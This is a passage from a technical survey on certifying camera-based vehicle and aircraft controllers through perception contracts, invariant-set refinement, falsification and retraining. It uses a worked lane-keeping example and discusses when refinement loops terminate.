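$$R_0 = R,\qquad R_{k+1} = \{x \in R_k : f(x,y)\in R_k \text{ for every } y\in M(x)\}.$$

A state that survives one round can fail the next, because the earlier round may have removed some of its successors. If a round removes nothing, the current set is an inductive invariant for the contract loop. The perception module then has to conform to the contract only in that set.

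According to *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets* (2016), Bertsekas introduced this iteration in 1972 for systems in which the controller can choose its input. His version keeps a state if some input works for every disturbance. Contract refinement holds the controller fixed and treats the perception error as the disturbance. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, analyse the fixed-controller version for linear systems whose coefficients and disturbances can change arbitrarily at every step.

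Two of their results don't depend on linearity, so they also hold for the contract loop. The first is that a largest invariant set exists, although it may be empty. A vehicle that starts in one invariant set stays in it, so any union of invariant sets is invariant, and the union of all of them is the largest. The second is that $R_k$ is the set of states from which the system is certain to stay in $R$ for the next $k$ steps. Each $R_k$ therefore contains the largest invariant set, and the intersection of all the $R_k$ is that set.

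Stopping the state iteration early is therefore dangerous. If an engineer interrupts it before a round leaves the set unchanged, DaRePC's result is too large and guarantees safety for only $k$ steps. Removing too many environments, by contrast, only makes the result smaller than it could be.

### The lane in full glare

In full glare, a vehicle more than 0.6 from the centre can move to an offset of at most $3|x|-1.4$. If the current set has half-width $w$, the next round therefore keeps offsets up to $(w+1.4)/3$. Starting from the whole lane, the half-widths are

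$$1,\quad 0.8,\quad 0.733,\quad 0.711,\quad 0.704,\ \ldots$$

The distance to 0.7 falls by a factor of three in each round but never reaches zero, so the iteration runs forever. After four rounds, the set still contains the offset 0.704, from which the worst errors take the vehicle to 0.711, 0.733, 0.8 and 1. On the fifth step, the vehicle reaches 1.6, well outside the lane.

Checking whether a set is invariant takes only one step. From 0.7, the vehicle can move at most to $3\times 0.7-1.4=0.7$, so the half-width 0.7 is invariant. From 0.69, it can move at most to 0.67, so 0.69 is also invariant. The engineer can use the iteration to estimate the limit, then test a set slightly inside it.

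The smaller set is better to certify. At 0.7, the proof fails if the true error exceeds the contract's bound by any amount. At 0.69, the vehicle would stay inside the set even if the error exceeded the bound by 0.04 at the set's edge.

For linear systems, the same 2016 paper also gives an algorithm that approximates the largest set from the inside, and the result is itself invariant. Wang and Axehill prove that the outer iteration stops after finitely many rounds for stable linear systems if the requirement is bounded and contains a closed invariant set in its interior. The glare example has such a set but fails the stability condition, because beyond 0.7 the worst errors push the vehicle further away at every step.

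The largest invariant set is harder to compute for nonlinear systems. *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* (2019) gives the iteration for a general system $x' = f(x)$, and if it terminates, the result is the largest invariant set. But *Computation of the maximal invariant set of discrete-time linear systems* (2019) describes exact computation for general nonlinear systems as an open problem, and reports that it was unsolved even for linear systems with arbitrary non-convex constraints. An engineer working with a real vehicle will have to approximate. Overestimating where a state can go is safe because it only removes states that could have stayed, but rounding the remaining set outwards to a simpler shape is unsafe because it brings back states that had to be removed.

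### When no states survive

Now replace the glare bound with $|d|\le 0.2+1.2|x|$, so that the error grows everywhere in the lane. The next offset is at most $1.1|x|+0.1$, and the half-widths are

$$1,\quad 0.818,\quad 0.653,\quad 0.503,\quad 0.366,\quad 0.242,\quad 0.129,\quad 0.026.$$

The eighth round removes all the remaining states. Even a vehicle at the centre can leave the lane, because eight worst-case errors in the same direction take it to an offset of 1.14. No smaller region avoids this, since the errors near the centre are enough to start the drift and each step enlarges it.

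Perception error sets a minimum size for an invariant set as well as a maximum. With a constant error of 0.2, the vehicle can drift 0.2 from the centre whatever the starting point, so no invariant set can be narrower than that. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) generalises this result to a class of robust controllers. If the measurement error is below one threshold, the original safe set stays invariant. If it is between that threshold and a second, higher one, only a somewhat larger set is guaranteed to be invariant. An engineer who starts from too small a set must therefore check that the larger set still fits inside the safety requirement.

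Wang and Axehill show that, for stable linear systems with bounded disturbances and a closed requirement, the largest invariant set is nonempty exactly when the smallest closed invariant set fits inside the requirement. If the error bound is $0.2+a|x|$ with $a$ below 1, the smallest invariant half-width is $0.2/(1-a)$, which reaches the lane edge at $a=0.8$. When $a$ is between 0.8 and 1, the vehicle's drift stays bounded, but the smallest invariant set is wider than the lane, so the iteration ends with the empty set.

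An empty result may also come from a loose contract. With the constant bound of 2.2 for full glare, the first round removes every state, whereas the bound that follows the error keeps every state up to 0.7. The engineer should therefore remove slack from the contract before removing states.

### Trading states against environments

The iteration gives a single largest set of states for each range of glare. A set with half-width $w$ above 0.6 is invariant for glare up to $\bar e$ if $0.5w+0.1+2.5\bar e(w-0.6)\le w$, which means

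$$\bar e \le \frac{w-0.2}{5(w-0.6)}.$$

A half-width of 0.7 allows glare up to 1, 0.8 allows up to 0.6, 0.9 allows up to 0.47, and 1 allows up to 0.4. DaRePC found the last combination, a half-width of 1 with glare up to 0.4, because it never removes a state.

None of these four regions contains another, and the smallest range of states and glare that includes them all is the whole lane in full glare, which is unsafe, so there is no single largest certified region. A loop that may drop either states or environments will return different regions depending on which it drops first. Pin and Parisini describe the same trade-off as the problem of finding the largest uncertainty under which a given set stays invariant.

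If the glare stays constant throughout a run, the engineer can combine several of these claims, for example one for the whole lane at glare up to 0.4 and another for the inner 0.7 at any glare level. Every run that starts in a covered combination of state and glare then falls under one of the claims. This no longer works if the glare can rise during a run. The first claim covers a vehicle at offset 0.95 in a glare of 0.4, but if the glare rises to 1, the vehicle's next offset can be 1.45.

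The choice also depends on where the vehicle starts. If the controller has to take over anywhere in the lane, the engineer has to keep the edge and give up certification in glare. If the driver switches it on only near the centre, the region with half-width 0.7 may be enough. But the camera can't confirm the starting position. Miao and colleagues point out that the true state is not available while the system is running, and in full glare a vehicle at the lane edge can receive an estimate of exactly zero. Another sensor or the driver has to confirm that the vehicle is inside the certified region.

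### Joining contracts learned cell by cell

Dropping states also matters when an engineer has a separate contract for each part of the state space. Perceptor's lane-tracking study divided the states into 40 cells, of which 30 were safe under the relaxed invariant. This does not establish that the union of those 30 is safe, because a car in a safe cell may drive into an unsafe one, and Astorga and colleagues prove safety only if the module satisfies the contract in every state the system can reach.

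The rule that a union of invariant sets is invariant doesn't apply to safe cells. It requires each set to keep the system inside it, whereas a safe cell guarantees only that one step from it is safe. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) uses the rule to show that a largest invariant set exists.

In the running example in full glare, the engineer divides the offsets into cells 0.2 wide and calls a cell safe if no vehicle in it can leave the lane in one step. The four inner cells pass and together reach 0.8. But a vehicle at 0.8 can move to 1, which is in the cell that failed, so the engineer must also drop the cell from 0.6 to 0.8. From the remaining three cells the vehicle moves to at most 0.4, so the process ends with a half-width of 0.6. With cells 0.1 wide, it ends at 0.7. Using cells guarantees that the iteration stops, because there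 are only finitely many to drop, but it removes a whole cell whenever one state in it fails.

The same procedure would probably remove all of Perceptor's cells. The inner cells would go first, because the contracts near the lane centre can admit any estimate, and six bad estimates in a row could turn a car pointing straight ahead beyond the headings that the study covers. The outer safe cells would go next, because a car there that steers correctly ends up in an inner cell. Contracts that are individually correct may therefore be too permissive to combine, although the car itself could still be safe, since the real module is accurate near the centre. Relearning the inner contracts with a smaller threshold $\rho$, so that they rule out long runs of bad estimates, might fix the problem.

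### Published methods that restrict the region

The published methods closest to dropping states under a contract come from control theory. They choose a region where perception is good before designing or checking the controller.

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) starts from the states in the training data. It proves that if the error at a training state is small and grows at a bounded rate with distance, the error stays within a chosen tolerance $\gamma$ in some neighbourhood of that state. The region consists of these neighbourhoods. The growth rate is unknown, so a second learning step estimates it by adding a margin to the largest observed rate. A robust control method then uses the error bound.

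The engineer must choose a tolerance $\gamma$ that lets the system stay in the region. In the running example, suppose all the training data come from within 0.6 of the centre, where the error is at most 0.2, and in full glare the error grows by at most 5 per unit of distance. A tolerance of 1 then gives a region of half-width 0.76. A vehicle at its edge can move to $0.38+0.5=0.88$, where the error bound no longer applies. A tolerance of 0.7 gives a region of half-width 0.7, and from there the vehicle can move to at most 0.7. The engineer thus reaches the same limit as before with one constant error bound fitted to this region.

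*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) starts from a small set in which the estimation error has a known bound, such as an area where a camera can pick out many visual features. The paper shows that if a controller designed for perfect knowledge of the state keeps the system in that set with enough robustness, it also keeps the system there when it acts on estimates. In the running example, the states within 0.6 of the centre would serve as such a set.

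*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) shrinks a region using whole simulated runs, so it doesn't need repeated rounds. A neural network learns a score for how safe each state is. The method then finds the highest score of any state from which the system failed and keeps only the states that score above it. The sampling yields a bound that holds with high confidence. The method corrects errors in the learned score, not in perception, but the same step could apply to a loop that includes a camera. In the running example, it would probably keep some states beyond 0.7, because simulated errors are rarely the worst the contract allows several times in a row. Those states would be safe with high probability, but the contract would not prove them safe.

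## Searching for failures by simulation and redesigning the controller

Perceptor and DaRePC both rely on a verifier, which needs equations for how the vehicle moves. Nobody has equations that a verifier can handle for a full driving simulator with traffic and weather, but an engineer can still run the simulator many times and look for a run that breaks the requirement. A falsifier is a program that automates this search. It picks an initial state and an environment, simulates the closed loop with the real perception module, and scores how close the run came to a violation. It uses the scores to choose the next run. In the running example, the score could be 1 minus the largest offset, so a negative score means the vehicle left the lane.

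A failing run is a real counterexample, at least in the simulator, because the perception module returned the estimates in that run. A falsifier therefore avoids the false alarms that verifiers can raise, but it can miss failures, so finding none does not prove that the system is safe.

### Searching where perception errors matter

A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ values, so a falsifier can't search over images directly. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, narrow the search by first simulating without any images:

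1. Assume that perception is always right, and find the initial conditions from which the system is safe. Better perception can't help the others.
2. Assume that perception is always wrong, and find the safe initial conditions again.
3. Keep the conditions that are safe in step 1 and unsafe in step 2. They call this set the region of uncertainty.
4. Generate images for conditions in that region, run the network on them without the rest of the system, and keep the ones it gets wrong.
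5. Simulate the full system on those cases.

They tried this on an emergency-braking system approaching a stationary car, with initial speeds up to 40 mph and distances up to 60 m. Radar measures the last 30 m, and beyond that an image classifier has to detect the car. The classifier therefore matters only when the vehicle starts more than 30 m away and fast enough for a late warning to cause a collision. For step 4 they varied the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture. The image classifier AlexNet tended to miss a car in the middle of the road when the picture was dim. With such a picture, a vehicle starting at 27 mph from 45 m crashed. When they moved the car to one side, the classifier detected it and the vehicle stopped in time. Another network, Inception-v3, had an isolated failure at about 5 m, which was harmless because radar was already measuring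 the distance there.

The two assumptions miss some cases because a module that is wrong only some of the time can be worse than one that is always wrong. A module that always reports an obstacle on an empty road keeps a parked car parked, which is safe. A module that occasionally reports a false obstacle makes a moving car brake suddenly in traffic. The search would miss this failure because the region of uncertainty leaves out any condition that is safe under both assumptions. A contract that allows either answer at every step would include it. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same decomposition could support a proof, given a verifier for the simplified systems and a way to cover the whole region, but leave this to future work.

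Later work mostly reduces the computation the search needs. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) replaces a computationally demanding neural controller with a simple linear program that imitates it, so that the falsifier seldom has to run the original. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) likewise measures the efficiency of a search by how often it queries the neural controller. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a tool, FREAK, that learns a linear model of the whole system and computes the model's worst trajectory. If the real system doesn't reproduce the violation, FREAK collects more simulations and fits the model again. This is the same cycle as in CEGAR, but used to find a failure.

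### Refitting the error model and redesigning the controller

Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, use failing runs to change the controller. They describe perception by a map from each state to a set of possible estimates. This error model has the same form as a perception contract, and at the start it says that perception is perfect. Each round has three steps:

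1. Design. Search for controller parameters that keep the system safe for every estimate the error model allows. If the search fails, the loop reports failure.
2. Search. Run a falsifier on the simulator with the real module. If it finds no failing run within a fixed number of tries, the loop reports success.
3. Refit. Add the failing runs to those from earlier rounds and fit a new error model to all of them. If the model hasn't changed, the loop reports failure. Otherwise, return to step 1.

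Step 2 uses the toolkit from *VERIFAI* (2019) with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the scores of past runs to predict where the next run is likely to fail.

To refit the model, the method groups all the state-estimate pairs from the failing runs into clusters of similar pairs. For each cluster, it draws the smallest box around the states and fits two linear functions that enclose the estimates from below and above. Inside a box, the model allows any estimate between the two functions. Where boxes overlap, it allows the estimates from all of them. Outside every box, it assumes no error.

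In the lane-keeping experiment, the car starts up to 0.4 m from the lane centre. It must stay within 1 m of the centre, and within 4 seconds it must be within 0.3 m and heading nearly straight along the lane. The steering command is $p_1\theta + p_2\hat d$, where $\theta$ is the heading error and $\hat d$ is the camera's estimate of the offset from the centre. The car measures $\theta$ accurately with a compass and a map. In the braking experiment, a neural network estimates the distance to traffic cones around a broken-down car. While the estimate is above $p_1$ metres, the controller only slows the car to $p_2$ metres per second, whatever the exact estimate. Once the estimate falls to $p_1$ metres or less, the controller brakes just hard enough to stop at the cones. The car must stop before the cones without being hit by a car following behind.

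| | Lane keeping | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| First controller | $p_1=-0.5$, $p_2=-0.8$ | $p_1=25$ m, $p_2=7.02$ m/s |
| Final controller | $p_1=-3.93$, $p_2=-0.63$ | $p_1=16.5$ m, $p_2=7.6$ m/s |
| Failing runs used | 11 | 40 |
| Times the model was refitted | a couple | 2 |

The final lane-keeping controller weights heading about six times as heavily as offset, up from about 0.6 times, because the camera's offset error is large away from the centre. In the braking experiment, the perception module sometimes estimated that distant cones were within 25 m, and the car braked so early that the car behind hit it. After the first refit, only a few failures remained, all with a broken-down car close in colour to the cones. The final braking controller uses the distance estimate only when it is below 16.5 m. At 7.6 m/s and the maximum braking of 2.5 m/s², a car needs about 11.6 m to stop,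 so this leaves about 5 m for errors.

The weakest part of the method is the assumption of perfect perception outside the boxes. The error model fails conformance as a contract wherever the module makes errors that no failing run has exposed. In the running example, if every failing run so far started near the right-hand lane edge, the model would assume perfect estimates on the left. Ghosh and colleagues intend the model only to capture the errors that the current controller can't handle, not to replace the module. The method therefore depends on the falsifier to expose the rest.

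Their results also show why a search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. The first lane-keeping controller failed in corner cases that did not appear in uniformly random simulations, so an engineer who ran only those simulations would have accepted it.

In the braking experiment, the error model's requirement covers the cones but not the car behind, so nothing in step 1 discourages braking too early. Only the falsifier checks for rear-end collisions. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that meeting the full requirement took some expertise in choosing the form of the controller.

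### How much a controller can compensate

The running example shows what a redesign can achieve. Let the vehicle steer away a fraction $k$ of the estimated offset, instead of half. In full glare, a vehicle at offset $w$ beyond 0.6 can then move to at most

$$(1-k)w + k(5w-2.8) = w + k(4w-2.8).$$

For every $k$ between 0 and 1, this is no larger than $w$ only if $w \le 0.7$, so tuning the steering strength doesn't enlarge the certified region.

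Suppose instead that the vehicle holds its position when the estimate is between $-1.2$ and 1.2, and otherwise moves 0.5 towards where the estimate places the centre. In full glare, the estimate can exceed 1.2 only if the vehicle is more than 0.67 to the right of the centre, so the correction takes it to an offset between 0.17 and 0.5. The same holds on the left. The whole lane is therefore an inductive invariant in full glare, without excluding any states or environments or changing the contract.

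However, a vehicle within 0.67 of the centre never corrects its position. This is safe only because nothing else moves the vehicle. If a crosswind could push it even slightly in either direction, no controller that uses only the current estimate could guarantee safety across the whole lane. The vehicle can receive an estimate of zero at either edge, but it must steer in opposite directions at the two edges.

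Two methods choose a safe action while the vehicle is running, but both have difficulty when different possible states require different actions. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* computes a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and allows an action only if it is acceptable for every state in the set. For an estimate of zero in full glare, the only such action in the running example is to hold position. Miao and colleagues instead act on the riskiest state in the set, which works if any action that is safe for a riskier state is also safe for a less risky one. Braking for the nearest possible car meets this condition if nobody is following, because the vehicle would also stop in time for a car further away. Steering doesn't meet it when the vehicle could be at either lane edge, since steering away from one edge would send it out of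 the lane if it were at the other. In their cruise-control tests, the correction added only 2.8% to the average completion time.

### Retraining the network on its failures

If the controller can't compensate, the engineer can try to improve the network. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, proposed adding the images that a network misclassifies to its training set. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) report the best-documented test on a complete system in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a wing camera to steer an aircraft along the centre line of a runway. In each 30-second simulation, the aircraft starts up to 8 m off the line and must come within 1.5 m of it in the first 10 seconds, then stay there until the end.

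The original system met this requirement in only 55.2% of about 4,000 random runs. Fremont and colleagues plotted the scores against each condition to find out why. The aircraft did badly in the early morning and veered off where another runway crossed its own. It also did badly on some clear afternoons, although the runway was brightly lit. The aircraft's shadow was in the picture at those times, and the fluctuations disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator. They then repeated the failing runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates. Every run met the requirement, so the network's errors had caused all the failures.

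They generated new training sets of the same size as the original and trained the network again:

| Training images | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, more images of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the gain came from covering a wider range of conditions, before anyone targeted particular failures. The extra images of the crossing improved the network there but made it worse along the rest of the runway. In a separate test, Fremont and colleagues further trained the network that had reached 82%, using 20% more images. Images from general conditions raised the figure to 85%, images from a distribution concentrated on failures left it at 82%, and images of the crossing alone lowered it to 73%.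 The researchers say a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system.

A braking experiment in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) had a similar result. Two networks retrained with misclassified images reached about 92% accuracy on validation images, but neither prevented the collision in the configuration that had caused it. The vehicle braked earlier and hit the obstacle at a lower speed.

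More recent work chooses training images by their effect on the whole system. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, trained a neural network to approximate the set of states from which TaxiNet will eventually leave the runway, for several times of day and cloud conditions. This set didn't match the states with large perception errors, because some large errors did no harm while some small ones built up until the aircraft left the runway. The mismatch counts against choosing images by the size of the error, and against DaRePC's rule for dropping environments.

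Retraining once on images from the failing states shrank the failing set by 20%, but the new network did worse in some states that the old one had handled well. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, in which training on new data undoes what a network learned earlier. They also kept the original network and trained a second one to recognise images that lead to failure. Each time the second network flagged an image, the aircraft slowed by 0.01 m/s, so it could eventually stop. This cut the failing set by 42%, from 25.75% of the state space to 14.83%. Part of that improvement is easy to get because a stopped aircraft can't leave the runway.

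Developers of driving models now run similar loops on a larger scale. *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes a loop that sorts closed-loop failures by cause before adding data. If the model never proposed the right manoeuvre, it needs new examples. If it proposed the manoeuvre but ranked it too low, people review the rankings. Tests of the retrained model then reveal the next failures.

### What has to be checked again

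Redesigning the controller or retraining the network can avoid excluding states or environments from the safety claim, but part of the earlier evidence then no longer applies.

| Response | States and environments covered | What the engineer has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten the contract | Unchanged | Both checks, with fresh data for conformance |
| Drop environments | Fewer environments | Refit the contract and check correctness |
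| Drop states | Fewer states | Show that the system stays in the remaining states |
| Redesign the controller | Can stay the same | Correctness, and conformance wherever the new controller takes the system outside the tested states |
| Retrain the network | Can stay the same | All conformance tests, and correctness if the contract changes |

A new controller doesn't change what the module returns in a given state, so the recorded estimates remain valid. But Perceptor's labels are no longer reliable, because an estimate that was safe under the old controller may be unsafe under the new one. Data collected along the old controller's paths may also miss states that the new one visits. If the module uses past images, as the racing drone's does, even the recorded estimates may be out of date, because the new controller produces different sequences of images.

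Retraining the network, by contrast, means that the recorded estimates no longer come from the network in use. It doesn't change $M_{\max}$, the set of estimates that keep the system in its invariant, because $M_{\max}$ depends only on the controller, the vehicle's motion and the invariant. An engineer who already has a correct contract can therefore test the new network against it, and if the network conforms, the old correctness proof still applies. Fremont et al. and Chakraborty et al. had no contract, so they had to evaluate the whole closed loop again after retraining.

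Ghosh and colleagues report from experience that changing the controller takes far less data than improving the perception module, and they needed only 11 and 40 failing runs. But each of their controllers had only two adjustable parameters, and in both experiments the controller could rely on another signal instead, such as the compass heading. When there is no such signal, as for the vehicle in glare and a crosswind, the engineer has to improve perception, add a sensor or narrow the claim.

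## When the refinement loop terminates

A refinement loop runs another check after every response to a counterexample, so it could continue indefinitely. Li and colleagues prove that DaRePC always stops if the perception module, the verifier and the requirement meet certain conditions. When a learner and a solver take turns, as in Perceptor, the general guarantee of termination depends on how many contracts the learner can choose from.

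### DaRePC's completeness theorem

The theorem states that DaRePC always returns either a correct contract or a real counterexample. It assumes that the contracts conform, and that four other conditions hold:

- Repeated shrinking reduces the set of environments to the nominal environment $e_d$ alone, and repeated splitting reduces a cell to a single initial state.
- As the environments shrink to $e_d$, the contract $M(x)$ shrinks at every state to the one estimate $h(x,e_d)$.
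- As the cell and the environments shrink, the verifier's reachable sets close in on a single run. Li and colleagues note that many verifiers do this, especially those that work from simulations.
- Safety and violation both hold with a margin. Around every state of a safe run there is a small ball that lies inside $R$, and a violating run passes through a state with a ball around it that lies wholly outside $R$.

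Write $\alpha$ for the nominal run from some initial state, $X_n$ for the cell around that state after $n$ splits, and $E_n$ for the environments after $n$ shrinks. The first three conditions imply that for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is an $n$ with

$$\mathrm{Reach}(X_n, M_{E_n}, t) \subseteq B_\varepsilon(\alpha(t)) \quad\text{for every } t,$$

where $B_\varepsilon(\alpha(t))$ is the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the run. With enough refinement, the computed sets fit inside any tube around the nominal run, however thin. Li and colleagues then prove four statements:

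1. If some nominal run violates the requirement, DaRePC finds a violation. The run has a ball outside $R$ around one of its states. After enough refinement, the reachable set fits inside that ball, so it lies wholly outside $R$ and DaRePC returns the cell.
2. Every counterexample it returns is real. By conformance, the real runs lie inside the reachable sets, and one of those sets lies outside $R$.
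3. If every nominal run is safe, DaRePC finds a contract. After enough refinement, the reachable sets fit inside the balls around the safe runs, so they stay in $R$.
4. Every contract it returns is correct, because DaRePC stops only when every cell has passed its check.

Only the nominal environment determines how the loop ends. A system that is safe in clear daylight with some margin always gets a contract, however badly it behaves in glare. The theorem also covers initial sets with both safe and unsafe starting points. DaRePC may keep splitting the cells between them, but it takes cells from a queue, so it still reaches the one with the clear violation.

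The last statement also relies on each new contract lying inside the previous one, because DaRePC doesn't recheck cells that have passed. Contracts can converge without being nested this way. An engineer can avoid relying on nesting by rechecking all the dropped cells against the final contract.

### Whether one margin serves every starting point

In the third statement, the amount of refinement needed depends on the run. DaRePC stops only if a single finite amount is enough for every run.

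This can fail when the initial set leaves out its own boundary. Suppose the requirement is $|x| < 1$, which excludes the lane edges, and vehicles may start anywhere that satisfies it. Every vehicle then starts with a positive margin, but vehicles can start arbitrarily close to an edge, so no single positive margin holds for all of them. If the verifier stores cells as closed intervals, the outermost cell includes 1 before the vehicle has moved, however many times the verifier splits it.

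DaRePC always terminates if the initial set is closed and bounded. If it ran forever, it would split infinitely many cells, and since each split produces only two halves, there would be an endless chain of failed cells, each inside the one before. The chain would converge to a single state, which belongs to the initial set because the set is closed. The nominal run from that state is either safe or unsafe by some margin. Each failure in the chain also shrinks the environments, so for some cell in the chain the reachable sets lie within that margin. DaRePC would have dropped or returned that cell instead of splitting it, so it cannot run forever. Both initial sets that Li and colleagues used for AutoLand are closed boxes, so they meet this condition.

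The assumption about reachable sets includes a stronger condition, that the nominal system behaves continuously. If AutoLand's network switched from one runway marking to another as the aircraft moved a few centimetres, the position estimate would jump. Every cell containing that position would contain two quite different runs, so its reachable sets could never shrink to a single run. The loop might still terminate, because both runs may stay well inside $R$, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

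The number of steps matters too. A landing has finitely many steps, so the smallest of its margins is positive. On an endless drive, the vehicle could come a little closer to the boundary at every step without ever crossing it.

### Whether the contract really closes in on the module

The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. For DaRePC's ball to shrink to a single estimate, the regression that sets its centre has to reproduce the module's nominal output exactly. A neural network's error varies irregularly between states, and a simple regression can't follow every variation, so the ball keeps some radius even when only one environment is left.

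In the running example, suppose the module is exact when there is no glare but the fitted ball still has a radius of 0.2. Vehicles start anywhere in the lane and must be within 0.55 of the centre after one step. From the lane edge, the real vehicle moves to 0.5, so it is safe with a margin of 0.05, but the contract allows it to reach 0.6, which violates the bound. Splitting the initial states or removing glare doesn't help, because the violation remains at the single state $x = 1$ without glare. DaRePC would therefore run forever, even though the vehicle is safe. The loop can stop only if the margin is larger than the effect of the leftover radius on the vehicle's next position, which is 0.1 here.

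In Li and colleagues' test with 80,000 recorded samples, each shrink removed about 4% of them, so recorded data run out quickly. DaRePC normally avoids this by drawing new samples for every contract, which requires a simulator or some other way to produce images on demand.

With a fixed data set, the number of possible shrinks depends on the conformance target. At the paper's failure probability of 0.001, the inequality needs about 34,500 samples to support a target of 99%, even if every sample falls inside the contract. If each shrink removes 4% of the remaining samples, a set of 80,000 falls below that number after about 20 shrinks, and the drone study took 23. A target of 85% needs only 154 samples, so the same data would last for about 150 shrinks. When too few samples remain to support the target, the loop stops without an answer.

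If every sample falls inside the ball, a sharper inequality would need only about 690 samples for the 99% target. But the ball would then have to contain the worst outlier, which makes correctness harder to prove. An engineer with a fixed data set should at least record many images in the nominal environment, since the loop may end up with little other data.

### A nominal environment that is only just safe

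To see how the margin affects the result, we remove the constant 0.2 from the running example's error bound, so that perception is exact without glare, and let the contract match the new bound exactly. Vehicles start anywhere in the lane and must be within $0.5 + m$ of the centre after one step. Without glare, a vehicle from the lane edge arrives exactly 0.5 from the centre, so $m$ is the nominal margin. With glare up to $\bar e$, it can arrive $0.5 + \bar e$ from the centre, so the proof succeeds exactly when $\bar e \le m$. Suppose each shrink halves the range of glare.

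| Nominal margin $m$ | Shrinks | Glare covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0 to 0.063 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.0078 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0 to 0.00098 |
| 0 | never stops | |

With $m = 0$, the vehicle is safe without glare, but the proof fails if the contract includes any glare. Every reachable set also contains the safe nominal runs, so none lies wholly outside the requirement. DaRePC therefore keeps shrinking the set of environments, and if the engineer interrupts it, the current set has not been proven safe.

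A thin margin is a problem even when the loop terminates. Ten shrinks take little longer than four, but the resulting contract covers practically no glare. The engineer can check for thin margins beforehand, with little computation, by simulating the system in the nominal environment from many initial states and measuring the smallest distance to the boundary of $R$. DaRePC assumes only that one initial state is safe in the nominal environment, and one safe run gives no information about the margins from other initial states.

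### Infinitely many candidate contracts

Perceptor keeps the environments fixed, so its search ends only when the learner proposes a correct contract. The contracts are decision trees with real-valued thresholds, so there are infinitely many candidates, and ruling them out one at a time may never finish.

In the running example, any estimate $y$ below zero breaks the strict invariant for vehicles with offsets between 0.4 and 0.8. If the learner always picks a threshold that just excludes the newest negative example, the solver might return $-1$, and the learner would propose $y > -1$. The solver could then return $-0.5$, $-0.25$, $-0.125$, and so on. Each candidate is better than the last, but none is correct, so the loop never ends even though $y \ge 0$ is a correct lower limit.

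Placing the threshold halfway between the nearest positive and negative examples does better. If the lowest recorded estimate is 0.3, each counterexample at least halves the distance from the threshold to 0.3. Starting from $-1$, at most three counterexamples bring that distance to 0.3 or less, which puts the threshold at zero or above and makes the lower limit correct. If the lowest recorded estimate is 0.001, reaching a correct lower limit can take ten. If the module has returned exactly zero, this argument doesn't bound the number of counterexamples.

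The argument fails with several quantities, because the tree may use a different quantity to separate each new counterexample from the positive examples. Astorga and colleagues modified their tree learner to increase the margins around examples, but this alone does not limit the number of rounds. Their longest search took 141 rounds, in a group of cells that averaged 15 rounds.

The features also affect what a failed search means. With 2D features, which contain only the errors, a safe pair and an unsafe pair can have the same error. No tree can separate them, so the learner can report that no contract exists. With 4D features, which contain the true values and the estimates, two different pairs always differ in some feature, so a large enough tree can separate any finite set of examples. Apart from numerical error, a 4D search can therefore fail only by stopping before it finishes. At constant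 speed with the relaxed invariant, the 4D search found no contract in seven of the 40 cells.

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) studies this kind of loop in general. When the class of candidates is finite, CEGIS always terminates provided each answer gives the learner new information, because every counterexample rules out at least the current candidate. When the class is infinite, termination depends on the class.

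They also ask whether better counterexamples would help. In their infinite case, the candidates are programs that decide membership in sets of whole numbers, so the results don't transfer directly to real-valued thresholds. A learner that receives the smallest counterexample each time can learn exactly the same classes as one that receives arbitrary counterexamples. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) reports the same equivalence. It also finds that limiting the size of counterexamples based on the examples already seen makes some classes learnable and others unlearnable. Jha and Seshia trace this to memory, since the size limit only hurts a learner that can store every example but sometimes helps one with bounded memory.

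These results concern which classes a loop can learn, not how many rounds it takes. The choice of counterexample can greatly affect the number of rounds. For example, Hsieh and colleagues construct ball contracts by using Gurobi to find the unsafe estimate nearest to the centre, and that single counterexample fixes the radius.

An engineer can make the class finite by rounding the thresholds. Multiples of 0.1 between $-2$ and 2, for example, give 41 candidates for the lower limit. A learner that starts at $-2$ and moves up one step per counterexample reaches zero after 20 counterexamples. Jha and Seshia also prove a lower bound for finite classes, the teaching dimension, which is the smallest number of examples that a helpful teacher needs to identify any member of the class. For these thresholds it is two, one example at the threshold and one just below it. The loop can take many more rounds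 because a solver does not necessarily return the most informative counterexamples.

For whole trees, finiteness is a weak guarantee because there can be so many of them. A tree of depth 3 makes up to seven comparisons, and with 8 features and 41 thresholds there are about $10^{20}$ such trees. Rounding may also remove the only correct contracts if the gap between the recorded estimates and the unsafe ones is narrower than the rounding step. The loop then ends and correctly reports that no contract in the class works.

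### A margin that limits the number of rounds

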